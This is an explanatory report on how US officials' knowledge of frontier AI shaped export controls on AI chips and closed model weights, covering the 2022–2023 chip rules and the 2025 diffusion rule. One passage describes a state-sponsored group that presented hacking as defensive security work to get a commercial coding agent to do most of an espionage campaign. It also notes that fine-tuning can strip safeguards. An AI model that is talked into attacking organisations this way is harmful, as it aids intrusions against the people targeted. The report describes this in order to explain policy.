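# How government knowledge of frontier AI capabilities shaped US export controls on model weights

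## Model weights, export licences and what a government can know

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. In January 2025 the United States placed the weights of the most advanced privately held models under export control, so that a company would need a government licence or an exception to send them abroad. It was the first export control on AI model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), and the government never enforced it. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would drop the rule, but the Commerce Department did not formally rescind it until November 2026. In June 2026, while the rule was still formally in place, the department ordered one American developer, Anthropic,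 to obtain licences before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models.

Officials justified controls of this kind by what the models could do, or soon would, such as helping a novice make a chemical weapon or breaking into computer networks. Such capabilities are hard to see from outside the company that trained the model, so officials have to learn about them from others, who may report late, be badly placed to judge, or have a stake in the outcome. The history of the controls is therefore partly a history of what the government knew about frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time), how it found out, and how much that knowledge mattered compared with trade, diplomacy and domestic politics. It also involves rival governments, because the Chinese government may interpret measures intended as precautions as attacks.

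### What weights are and why a copy matters

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user types in. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI diffusion rule. The rule describes how such a program is made. Engineers first design the operations and their order, called the architecture, and write them as code. At this stage the program produces nonsense. Training then feeds it large quantities of data while an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers that set how much each operation counts. When training ends, those numbers are the weights.

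Architectures and supporting code are often public, or a competent team can reconstruct them. Producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips running for several months or more, so most of the expense goes into producing the file that holds them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

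Export controls developed around goods such as machine tools, where diverting one machine gives a smuggler only that machine. But BIS argued in the diffusion rule that a single diversion of model weights could make their further spread impossible to stop, since anyone with basic computer equipment can store, copy and forward the file. A terrorist group that obtained the weights might have the model's full abilities permanently.

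The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, examined the deliberate release of weights in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Developers who publish their weights cannot take them back. A hosting site can remove the file, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point at which anyone could block it. Stolen weights might not spread, since a state that stole them might prefer to keep them to itself, but the owner still cannot recall them.

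Most users of an advanced closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the company can log requests, refuse some of them, suspend an account or switch the model off. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without these controls and can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training, and NTIA warned that it can remove the developer's safeguards.

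The contrast has limits. Users of closed models also get around safeguards, with cleverly worded requests or through fine-tuning services that the companies sell. And a very large model needs a lot of hardware to run, so someone who holds the weights and uses them heavily will probably depend on a commercial data centre, over which a government may have some control.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's commercial coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. By presenting the task as defensive security work, the operators got the agent to carry out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. They did not need the model's weights because they could use it through Anthropic's servers. That access also put Anthropic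 in a position to notice the attack, which it would not have been if the group had run a stolen copy of the model on its own machines.

### How a US export control works

BIS writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). An exporter has to determine whether the regulations apply to an item and, if they do, whether the particular transaction needs a licence.

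The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out what the regulations cover. They apply to everything inside the United States, American-made items wherever they are, foreign goods with enough controlled American content, and certain foreign goods made with American technology. They do not apply to published technology or software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting model weights online for anyone to download therefore takes them outside the regulations, although a competitor's similar model remains covered if it is kept private.

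To answer the second question, the exporter consults the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS created ECCN 4E091 for advanced closed weights. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, as opposed to finished goods or software. Items that fall under the regulations but have no entry on the list are designated EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a licence.

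An export licence is official permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a transaction that cannot otherwise go ahead, according to the National Law Review's guide. When an exporter applies, officials examine the item, the destination and the recipient. BIS may also run a pre-licence check to verify the recipient's identity and reliability. It announces in advance how it will approach each class of application. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason against it. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant must persuade officials to depart from a default refusal, and many firms will not try.

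A licence exception lets an exporter who meets its published conditions ship without applying for a licence. The diffusion rule contained one for companies from the United States and 18 friendly countries and territories, so the worldwide licence requirement on weights was much lighter for some recipients than others.

The heaviest restrictions fall on Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group consists of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which takes the count from the technology site TechCrunch. BIS names Macau separately. In its chip and weight rules, BIS also considers where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered, so it treats a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary as Chinese.

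Three further instruments extend these controls to situations that look nothing like a shipment.

Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Seeing the material on a screen or discussing it can be enough, and handing over a password that opens the material requires the same authorisation as handing over the material itself. US citizens and green card holders count as US persons, according to the University of Pittsburgh's guidance for researchers. The rule is a serious matter for AI companies because they employ many people who are neither.

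Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with specified American technology, or in a plant whose essential equipment comes from such technology. For weights, BIS in effect treated the data centre as the plant and its advanced chips as the essential equipment. A model that a French company trained in France on chips covered by the American rules could therefore come under US law, though the company would not necessarily need a licence.

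The third instrument is the is-informed letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The bureau's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) lists a letter's contents as the items or activities in question, the policy for reviewing applications, and how to apply. Ignoring the letter carries the same penalties as breaking a published rule. A letter may cover items that were previously uncontrolled, and BIS can use letters to act before a formal rule is ready, as it did with chip companies in 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The reasons for a control can be harder to reconstruct when it is imposed by letter, because a rule comes with a published explanation, while nothing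 in the guidance's list requires BIS to explain what evidence led to a letter, and outsiders may never see the letter.

Until 2026, US export controls applied to transfers of files and hardware but not to remote use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's advice to cloud companies that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The diffusion rule likewise placed no new restrictions on API access. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, however, covered providing its models to foreign persons, including those living in the United States. Because the company could not quickly distinguish them from other users, it switched the models off for everyone. The November rule then required a licence for remote use of advanced chips by companies from D:5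 countries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### Five ways a government learns what a model can do

A government can compel companies to report on their models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers training models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Compulsory reports can reach officials before a model is public. But officials learn only what companies are required to report, they rely on the companies' own test results, and the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The requirement also doesn't reach developers abroad, including Chinese laboratories.

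Companies may also agree to let government staff test a model before release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, does this testing. It gives officials their own measurements, which can be quite specific. A week after Kimi K3 launched, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published an assessment of the model, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. On a set of 41 recent software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what code the target runs, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to cross, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

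Even so, the figures need careful interpretation. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score rested on one benchmark, with a wide margin of error. Such tests give a minimum estimate of a model's ability, since a more skilful user may get more out of it. When testing requires the developer's consent, the developer can also influence which version the government sees and when.

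Intelligence agencies can gather information that reports and agreements don't cover, such as a rival's unreleased models, its stock of chips and its plans to steal weights. They are also the only channel that provides much information about a foreign government's intentions. But outsiders cannot check their findings. In the diffusion rule, for example, BIS cited the intelligence community's public threat assessment of February 2024 for the view that AI could lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction. Readers can learn from the citation that the agencies held this view, but not whether it came from an intercepted document or from published research that anyone could read.

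Sometimes a company comes to the government on its own initiative. It may know of a capability months before anyone else, and for closed models it alone has the usage logs, but it also chooses what to disclose. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI developers, who need enormous amounts of capital, have a commercial interest in announcing that their products are dangerous, because danger suggests power. That is a good reason to want a second source, though it does not make the claims false. Advertising danger can also lead to restrictions on a company's own sales. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and this kind of capability reportedly led to the June 2026 order.

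Public benchmarks are standard tests whose results anyone can read. They are inexpensive, their results are dated, and they allow comparisons between countries, which makes them a natural basis for estimating how far one country's models trail another's. NTIA recommended in 2024 that the government track the delay between a capability's appearance in closed models and its arrival in open ones. But benchmarks reveal little about unreleased models, and developers can train models specifically to score well on them. Beijing also sees the scores on the same day, so they give US officials no information that it lacks.

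All five channels can provide information late. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released the model. Officials then have to choose between acting on a forecast and acting after the fact, and a control based on a forecast produces different documents from one based on a test result.

### Four links and how to test them

The claim that knowledge of AI capabilities shaped the controls, and that the controls in turn fed a race, combines four claims: information about a capability reached officials, it changed what they believed, the changed belief altered the control, and a rival government read the control as escalation and acted on that reading. Assessing each claim separately guards against the common error of treating good evidence for one as support for the rest. If a reader gave each claim a 70 per cent chance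 of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent.

The links can also come apart. Beijing might read escalation into a control that owed nothing to any report about a model.

Political scientists call this method of studying single decisions process tracing. Evidence supports a causal link to the extent that it would be more likely if the link existed than if it did not. Timing alone is weak evidence because AI companies release improved models so often that almost any government decision will fall within weeks of a release, whether or not officials paid attention to it. Timing is more useful for ruling out links, since a report that arrived after a decision cannot have caused it. Documents from the time generally deserve more weight than recollections, because officials have reason to remember a controversial decision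 as well informed.

Good evidence that information reached officials includes a dated report, a test that government staff ran, a record of a briefing, or a citation in the rule. Testimony from someone who was present when officials received the information also counts, especially if a person with different interests confirms it. If a company published its results before officials acted, that proves only that officials could have read them.

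Showing that the information changed officials' beliefs requires evidence of what they believed before and after receiving it. The best evidence would be an assessment that officials revised after receiving the report, or a person who opposed a control but supported it after seeing a test. Much of what looks like learning may be a belief that officials already held. By October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, BIS had already concluded that foreign militaries would use advanced AI to speed up their planning and improve their weapons. Officials in Washington could have welcomed a later report that agreed with this without it changing anyone's mind.

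Whether belief then changed the control is the hardest of the four to establish, because many other things influence a regulation at the same time. The control's details can help show whether it would have looked the same without the knowledge. BIS set the threshold for weights at 10^26 operations and called training computation a reasonable proxy for performance. Officials could have written such a threshold from public research, without any confidential report. An order that singles out two models from one company is harder to explain unless somebody had given the government information about those models, though that information might have come from a press release.

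Factors other than government knowledge of AI capabilities may also explain changes in the controls. When the Trump administration abandoned the diffusion rule, it cited stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. When BIS announced the November 2026 rule, it noted that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign of a split within the government. The end of such a dispute may determine when a rule is issued. Internal drafts that changed after a briefing would be strong evidence that knowledge of capabilities affected a rule, as would an official's note, written at the time, that a particular test result had settled the argument.

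In formal models of arms races, each side is assumed to react to what it believes about the other. Establishing that a rival reacted to an actual export control requires evidence that its officials understood the control as a move against their country, and that they did something because of it that they would not have done otherwise. A countermeasure whose legal text names the American control is good evidence of both. So is an internal document that sets out the reasoning, though such documents rarely become public. A foreign ministry's protest is much weaker evidence if the ministry protests against nearly every American control. A subsidy programme that was in the budget a year before the control is not a response to it, even if a minister presents it as one. Silence is also hard to interpret, since a government that feels threatened may prefer to respond in secret.

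## The October 2022 chip controls and the aim of the largest possible lead

Before the United States put model weights under export control, it restricted the chips that companies need to produce them. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, made the thinking behind the chip controls public on 16 September 2022, in a speech to a summit on emerging technologies (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said that the country had followed a "sliding scale" in certain key technologies, under which it needed to "stay only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. He considered that approach out of date, and said that for technologies as foundational as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead as ...".

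### The end of the sliding scale

The two aims lead to very different controls. Suppose the best chips double in performance with each generation, and a government lets a rival buy any chip at least two generations old. The rival's chips will always have a quarter of the performance of the best ones, and officials will have to relax the limit each time a new generation appears. If they freeze the limit at today's best chip instead, the rival has half the performance after one generation and an eighth after three, unless it smuggles better chips or makes its own.

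Officials need an up-to-date estimate of how advanced a rival is if they want to keep a fixed lead over it. To pursue the largest possible lead, they need only believe that the technology is important and that a bigger lead justifies the lost sales and foreign resentment. A control with this second aim is therefore harder to trace to any particular report about what a rival, or an AI model, can do.

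Sullivan gave broad reasons and mentioned no AI model or test result. He expected computing, biotechnology and clean energy to matter most over the coming decade, and listed AI under computing, alongside microelectronics and quantum information systems. He described a competitor determined to overtake the United States and willing to devote almost limitless resources to doing so. He also argued that the restrictions placed on Russia earlier that year had shown that export controls could impose costs on an adversary and, over time, even degrade its battlefield abilities.

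The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended a more modest target than the largest possible lead. The commission, which Congress had set up and which Sullivan had addressed in 2021, said in its final report that year that the United States should stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics. It also warned that China would gain the upper hand in every domain of warfare if it leapfrogged the United States in chips. Sullivan expressed the same concern in his speech but did not specify a number of generations.

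In a *Foreign Affairs* essay after he left office, Sullivan recalled that American policy had for decades assumed that China was running the same race a few steps behind, and that the American lead would last. He was describing his own policy in hindsight, but his account agrees with what he said at the time.

Sullivan's speech explained a decision that officials had already begun to carry out. At the end of August, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had disclosed that it now needed licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) announced its new rule on 7 October, it described the rule as a successor to company-specific restrictions on chips essential for highly capable AI, and as part of a review of China policy that Under Secretary Alan Estevez had announced in July.

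### What the October 2022 rule controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted several stages of making chips and building supercomputers with them. It added an entry to the Commerce Control List, ECCN 3A090, for chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Communication speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips, which spend much of their time passing results to one another.

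Exporters needed a licence to send these chips, or computers containing them, to China. BIS would review most applications with a presumption of denial, and it expected about 1,600 extra applications a year. The rule also covered any item that an exporter knew was destined for a Chinese supercomputer, defined as a system capable of at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. It also restricted equipment for making advanced chips and barred US persons from supporting the production of such chips in China without a licence. For 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List (BIS's list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence), BIS extended its controls to more goods made abroad with American technology.

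The provisions took effect on 7, 12 and 21 October. BIS chose not to issue the equipment controls through a procedure that required prior public comment, citing an urgent need to counter China's actions.

BIS wrote that China was already using AI for military purposes. It said China was using advanced computing systems to improve the speed and accuracy of military decisions, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. According to BIS, China was also using supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and AI tools to monitor its citizens. BIS noted China's stated intention to lead the world in AI by 2030.

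### The chips that slipped under, and the 2023 revision

The 2022 control covered only chips that met both conditions, so a company could avoid it by designing a chip that met only one. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. They kept the originals' processing power for AI work but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes per second. Training on them was somewhat less efficient, but Nvidia could legally sell them to China.

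The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October, closed this gap. BIS dropped the data transfer condition, as the National Law Review noted in its summary, so that a slower connection no longer exempted a powerful chip. It also replaced the old performance score, which exporters had found ambiguous, with a more precise one called total processing performance (TPP):

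TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic arithmetic of a neural network. Manufacturers count this as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula, so one can calculate TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations per second on a chip's data sheet by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each input. A chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length offsets this. For example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts. Exporters must exclude the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for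 "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

If the control had used TPP alone, a Chinese company could have got around it by buying more small chips instead of fewer large ones, since three chips with a TPP of 1,600 add up to 4,800. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. A small chip with as high a performance density as a large controlled one is now controlled too.

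A data-centre chip falls into the upper tier of the 2023 control if it has either:

- a TPP of at least 4,800; or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

It falls into the lower tier if it has either:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92; or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

Chips in the lower tier could still go to China under a licence exception, but the exporter had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for it to decide whether to object. BIS mostly did not restrict chips for personal computers and games if their TPP was below 4,800.

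The table applies the formula to three Nvidia chips to show how they compare with the thresholds. For the A100, *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) takes a rate of 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second from Nvidia's data sheet, which gives 624 × 8 = 4,992. For the H100, the table uses Nvidia's published figures for the most powerful version. For the H20, a cut-down relative of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 revision, it uses reported specifications.

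| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Position under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Upper tier |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Upper tier |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside both tiers |

The H20's TPP is 2,368, below the 2,400 required by the first lower-tier test. Because its TPP is above 1,600, the density tests apply, but its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 that the second lower-tier test requires. Nvidia could therefore sell it to China without a licence until April 2025, when the government told the company it would need one. On paper the H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power. However, Gupta and colleagues point out that it has 96 gigabytes of memory against the H100's usual 80, and that neither TPP nor density accounts for memory. Memory can matter as much as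 arithmetic for running large models, and to some extent for training them.

BIS appears to have drawn the 2022 control around the A100, a chip that developers were then using to train large models. As the table shows, the A100 scored 4,992 against a limit of 4,800, and its data transfer rate exactly matched the limit of 600 gigabytes per second. BIS could set these limits using a data sheet and some knowledge of the industry, without testing what any model could do.

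In 2023, BIS extended the chip controls to more than 40 countries to stop resale to China, though it would presume approval of license applications for most of them. It also began to check where a buyer's parent company was headquartered. It placed no new limits on renting computing power remotely, but invited cloud companies to comment on possible further rules.

### What officials knew about AI

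No American developer had to report on its models when BIS wrote either chip rule. President Biden signed the order introducing that requirement on 30 October 2023, five days after the revised chip rule appeared in the *Federal Register*. Officials could still have learned about AI from intelligence, published research or companies that volunteered information. BIS's published justifications show which of these sources it was willing to cite.

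In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied mainly on its own earlier findings about Chinese organisations. In 2015 it had put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List for using American components to build two supercomputers that it believed were used for nuclear weapons work. It had added five organisations involved in the next generation of supercomputers in 2019, and seven more in 2021, including the chip designer Phytium, that it said supported China's armed forces. BIS also quoted the intelligence community's public threat assessment of April 2021, but the passages it chose concern China's nuclear arsenal and missile force. It gave no source for its statements about AI in military planning and electronic warfare.

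The evidence was more varied in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it had learned from open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models almost as well as the controlled ones. It also cited credible press reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. *Whack-a-Chip* mentions one such report, in which the *Financial Times* found that iFlytek and SenseTime, both under American sanctions, had gained access to A100s through a cloud provider. An advisory committee of industry specialists helped BIS write the new performance measure.

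This is a documented case of information changing a control, because BIS stated what it had learned and the changes in the rule correspond to it. But the information was about chips and how buyers obtained them. On AI, BIS quoted the 2023 threat assessment's finding that China was rapidly improving its AI and data analysis. It also warned that "frontier" models, a new term, could help design weapons or guide missiles. Since the first rule, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and leading developers had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models and share information about risks. Any of this may have influenced officials, but BIS did not name any model or cite any test in its justification.

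All this supports the view that the controls rested on a forecast. Officials expected AI to become militarily decisive and computing power to determine who had the best AI, and they acted before either was established. In the 2023 rule, for example, BIS responded to a public comment that China's military systems relied mostly on older chips made in China, which American controls would hardly affect. BIS conceded that this might be true of certain weapons but insisted, without citing evidence, that advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design advanced weapons. Sullivan's aim also fits this view, since a government that wants the largest possible lead need not wait for a dangerous capability to appear.

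Against this, BIS claimed to be describing the present when it wrote of China's "demonstrated intent and ability" to use the controlled items for military ends. Officials from several departments must have reasonable cause based on specific facts to put an organisation on the Entity List, so the earlier listings were more than guesses about the future. Some of them involved AI. SenseTime, one of the 28 organisations that BIS singled out in 2022, makes facial recognition software, and the government had sanctioned it in 2019 over the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang. Replying to comments a year after the 2022 controls, BIS attributed them to the speed of technological advances that could serve sensitive military purposes. Officials may also have seen classified reports on Chinese military AI that BIS could not cite.

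Both readings are partly right. Officials had evidence that China was using supercomputers for weapons design and AI for surveillance. BIS published nothing showing that they had comparable evidence about the large general-purpose models companies were buying A100s for, and ChatGPT came out almost eight weeks after the first rule. For those models, the controls depended on a prediction that China would need advanced American chips to keep up. Published research supported this prediction, since it had already linked a language model's performance to the computation used to train it. But the prediction was based on the general direction of the field rather than on any report about a dangerous model.

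Some evidence on the prediction came in November 2024, when the Chinese company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a language model that it said it had trained on H20s. Gupta and colleagues argue that efficient training software let Tencent build a state-of-the-art model on permitted hardware, and that limits based on chip performance were therefore unreliable. They compare Hunyuan-Large with other models whose weights anyone could download, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. This comparison doesn't show how it performed against the best closed models, or how much better a model Tencent could have trained with H100s. The result is strong evidence that the thresholds would not keep China from training advanced models. It is weaker evidence against Sullivan's aim, because a control that makes such training slower or more expensive may still lengthen the American lead.

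## How the January 2025 control on closed model weights worked

The chip controls could slow a Chinese developer trying to train an advanced model, but they did not stop it from obtaining one that another company had trained. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this problem in the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. Most of the rule deals with chips, but its third part and a new entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, deal with model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explained that BIS issued the rule as an interim rule, so the public could comment before a final version. The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May.

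The control generally required a licence to send the weights of a closed model to any country if training it had taken 10^26 or more operations. To determine whether it needed a licence, a company had to count the operations, check whether the recipient qualified for an exception, and compare its model with the best open-weight model then available.

### Counting the operations

BIS defined the controlled item as a model's "parameters", meaning any value the model learns during training. The count of operations covered pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and all later training, including fine-tuning. It excluded collecting and curating the data.

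The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the arithmetic with a very simple network. Suppose a model has N weights and its developer trains it on D pieces of data, which for a language model are tokens (words or parts of words). To process one token, the computer multiplies and adds once for each weight, which makes 2N operations. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes another 4N. The total is therefore:

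training operations = 6 × N × D

Leading models seem to be trained on around 15 trillion tokens, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). A model trained on that much data would reach 10^26 operations if it had about 1.1 trillion weights and used all of them for every token. If an Nvidia H100 chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40 per cent of its peak at 16-bit precision, a developer would need about 32,000 of them for 90 days to perform that many operations.

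A developer can also train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's ability with far less computation, so counting only its own training operations would understate what it can do. Under a BIS technical note, if more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the count. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well.

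Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text from a closed model. Training the closed model took 9 × 10^25 operations, and generating the text took 10^24. The company's total is 3 × 10^25 + 9 × 10^25 + 0.1 × 10^25, or 1.21 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. If the weights of the model that generated the text had been public, the total would have been 3.1 × 10^25. If the text itself had been public, or had accounted for only a twentieth of the training, the total would have been 3 × 10^25. A company that used several closed models to generate data had to count only the training of the largest, and never had to count an operation twice.

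### Who could receive the weights

BIS named the United States and 18 other countries and territories as low-risk destinations: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. It chose places whose governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and whose companies, in its view, could use advanced AI in ways that served common interests. The list included 10 of the European Union's 27 members but left out Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states. It also left out India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland.

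The Bureau of Industry and Security would presume approval of a licence application for a listed destination and denial for any other. In one passage of the preamble, it wrote that it would presume denial for "every license application" involving these weights, but a page later it wrote that it would presume approval for the listed destinations. The regulation itself prescribes a presumption of denial only for recipients headquartered outside those destinations.

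Companies would seldom have needed to apply for a licence to send weights to an ally, because BIS created an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It was the only licence exception open to 4E091 weights. It applied to companies with headquarters in a listed country, and to their subsidiaries, anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. A French company could receive weights in France, and an American company could keep them in its own data centre in Singapore, but not in one in China. A Singaporean company could not use the exception, because Singapore was not a listed country. Neither could the German subsidiary of a Chinese firm, because eligibility depended on where the ultimate parent had its headquarters.

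The exception came with security conditions, which BIS took from its guidelines for approved data centres. The site had to meet the US government's "high" standard for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. BIS allowed no windows in the core server areas and required either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The operator had to screen staff, and could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country.

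Some of the conditions required operators to store the weights on machines that no other organisation used, and to limit how much information could leave through any connection that led to the weights, even indirectly. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-defined interface. A two-terabyte file would leak out in six months at about 127 kilobytes per second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection. BIS gave operators until 15 January 2026 to meet these conditions. The exception appears to require them wherever a company stores weights abroad, although WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* describes them as applying only to storage outside the listed countries.

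A worldwide licence requirement could also have disrupted work inside American laboratories, because the deemed export rule treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague as an export. BIS therefore exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or another listed country. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a Californian laboratory could keep working with its weights without a licence. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when the government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, by contrast, it did not exempt the company's foreign staff until a later letter, and then for only one of the models.

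### Foreign-trained models, cloud providers and remote use

The foreign direct product rule extended the control to models trained abroad with 10^26 or more operations on chips subject to US controls. BIS argued that these models were just as dangerous as those trained in the United States.

A French company that trained a model of this size in France on Nvidia chips could have shared the weights with a Japanese company under the AIA exception. To send them to a Brazilian company, it would have needed a licence from BIS, which would have presumed denial. BIS specified that fine-tuning the model later on uncontrolled chips would not remove the control. The control would not have applied if the company had done all the training on chips outside American jurisdiction, but BIS believed that many foreign developers of advanced models depended on chips made with American technology.

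Cloud companies rent out chips that other companies use to train models. If an Indian company's American subsidiary trains a model in a data centre in Virginia, nothing leaves the country during training, but the subsidiary may then send the weights to its parent. BIS added this situation to its published list of "red flags", or warning signs for exporters. When a customer with headquarters outside the listed countries wanted to train a model covered by 4E091, the cloud provider was supposed to ask whether it intended to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

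A provider that did neither risked a charge of aiding and abetting if the customer exported the weights illegally. According to WilmerHale, this is a strict liability offence, so the government would not have to prove intent. BIS also restricted such training through the rule's chip controls. Companies that obtained chips under the AIA exception had to certify that they would not rent them to customers from outside the listed countries for training 4E091 models, unless BIS gave permission.

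Using a model through an API needed no licence until the Anthropic order of June 2026. BIS presented remote access as the way for the rest of the world to benefit from advanced models. In its guidelines for approved data centres, BIS said it would restrict API access there only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

### How the threshold could move

Two notes to the control list entry could raise the 10^26 minimum or allow exceptions to it. Both notes depended on the quality of open-weight models.

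Under Note 2, BIS did not control a closed model if its training had used less computation than a developer would need to match the most capable open-weight model. The required number, which can be called M, was not simply the amount of computation that had gone into the open model. To estimate it, someone would have to measure the open model's ability on a range of widely used benchmarks, then work out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained from scratch needed a licence only if it reached both M and 10^26:

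threshold = the larger of 10^26 and M

BIS reasoned that nobody who wanted to misuse AI would bother diverting a closed model if they could download a more powerful one. An exporter could rely on guidance from BIS, or on any technical opinions published by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. It could also ask BIS to classify its model. To give companies some certainty, BIS specified that M should not fall when training methods improved. Otherwise, a more efficient algorithm could have brought a previously exempt model back under control.

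Note 1 covered companies that take an open-weight model, train it further and keep the result private. The result is a closed model, and its operation count includes the original developer's training. Without an exemption, a company that made small changes to a very large open model could have needed a licence to send its own version abroad. BIS therefore allowed a certain amount of additional training. In the preamble it set the allowance as follows:

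allowance = the larger of 2 × 10^25 operations and 25 per cent of M

The two amounts are equal when M is 8 × 10^25. The fixed amount applies below that value, and the allowance grows with M above it. The table shows both calculations for four invented values of M.

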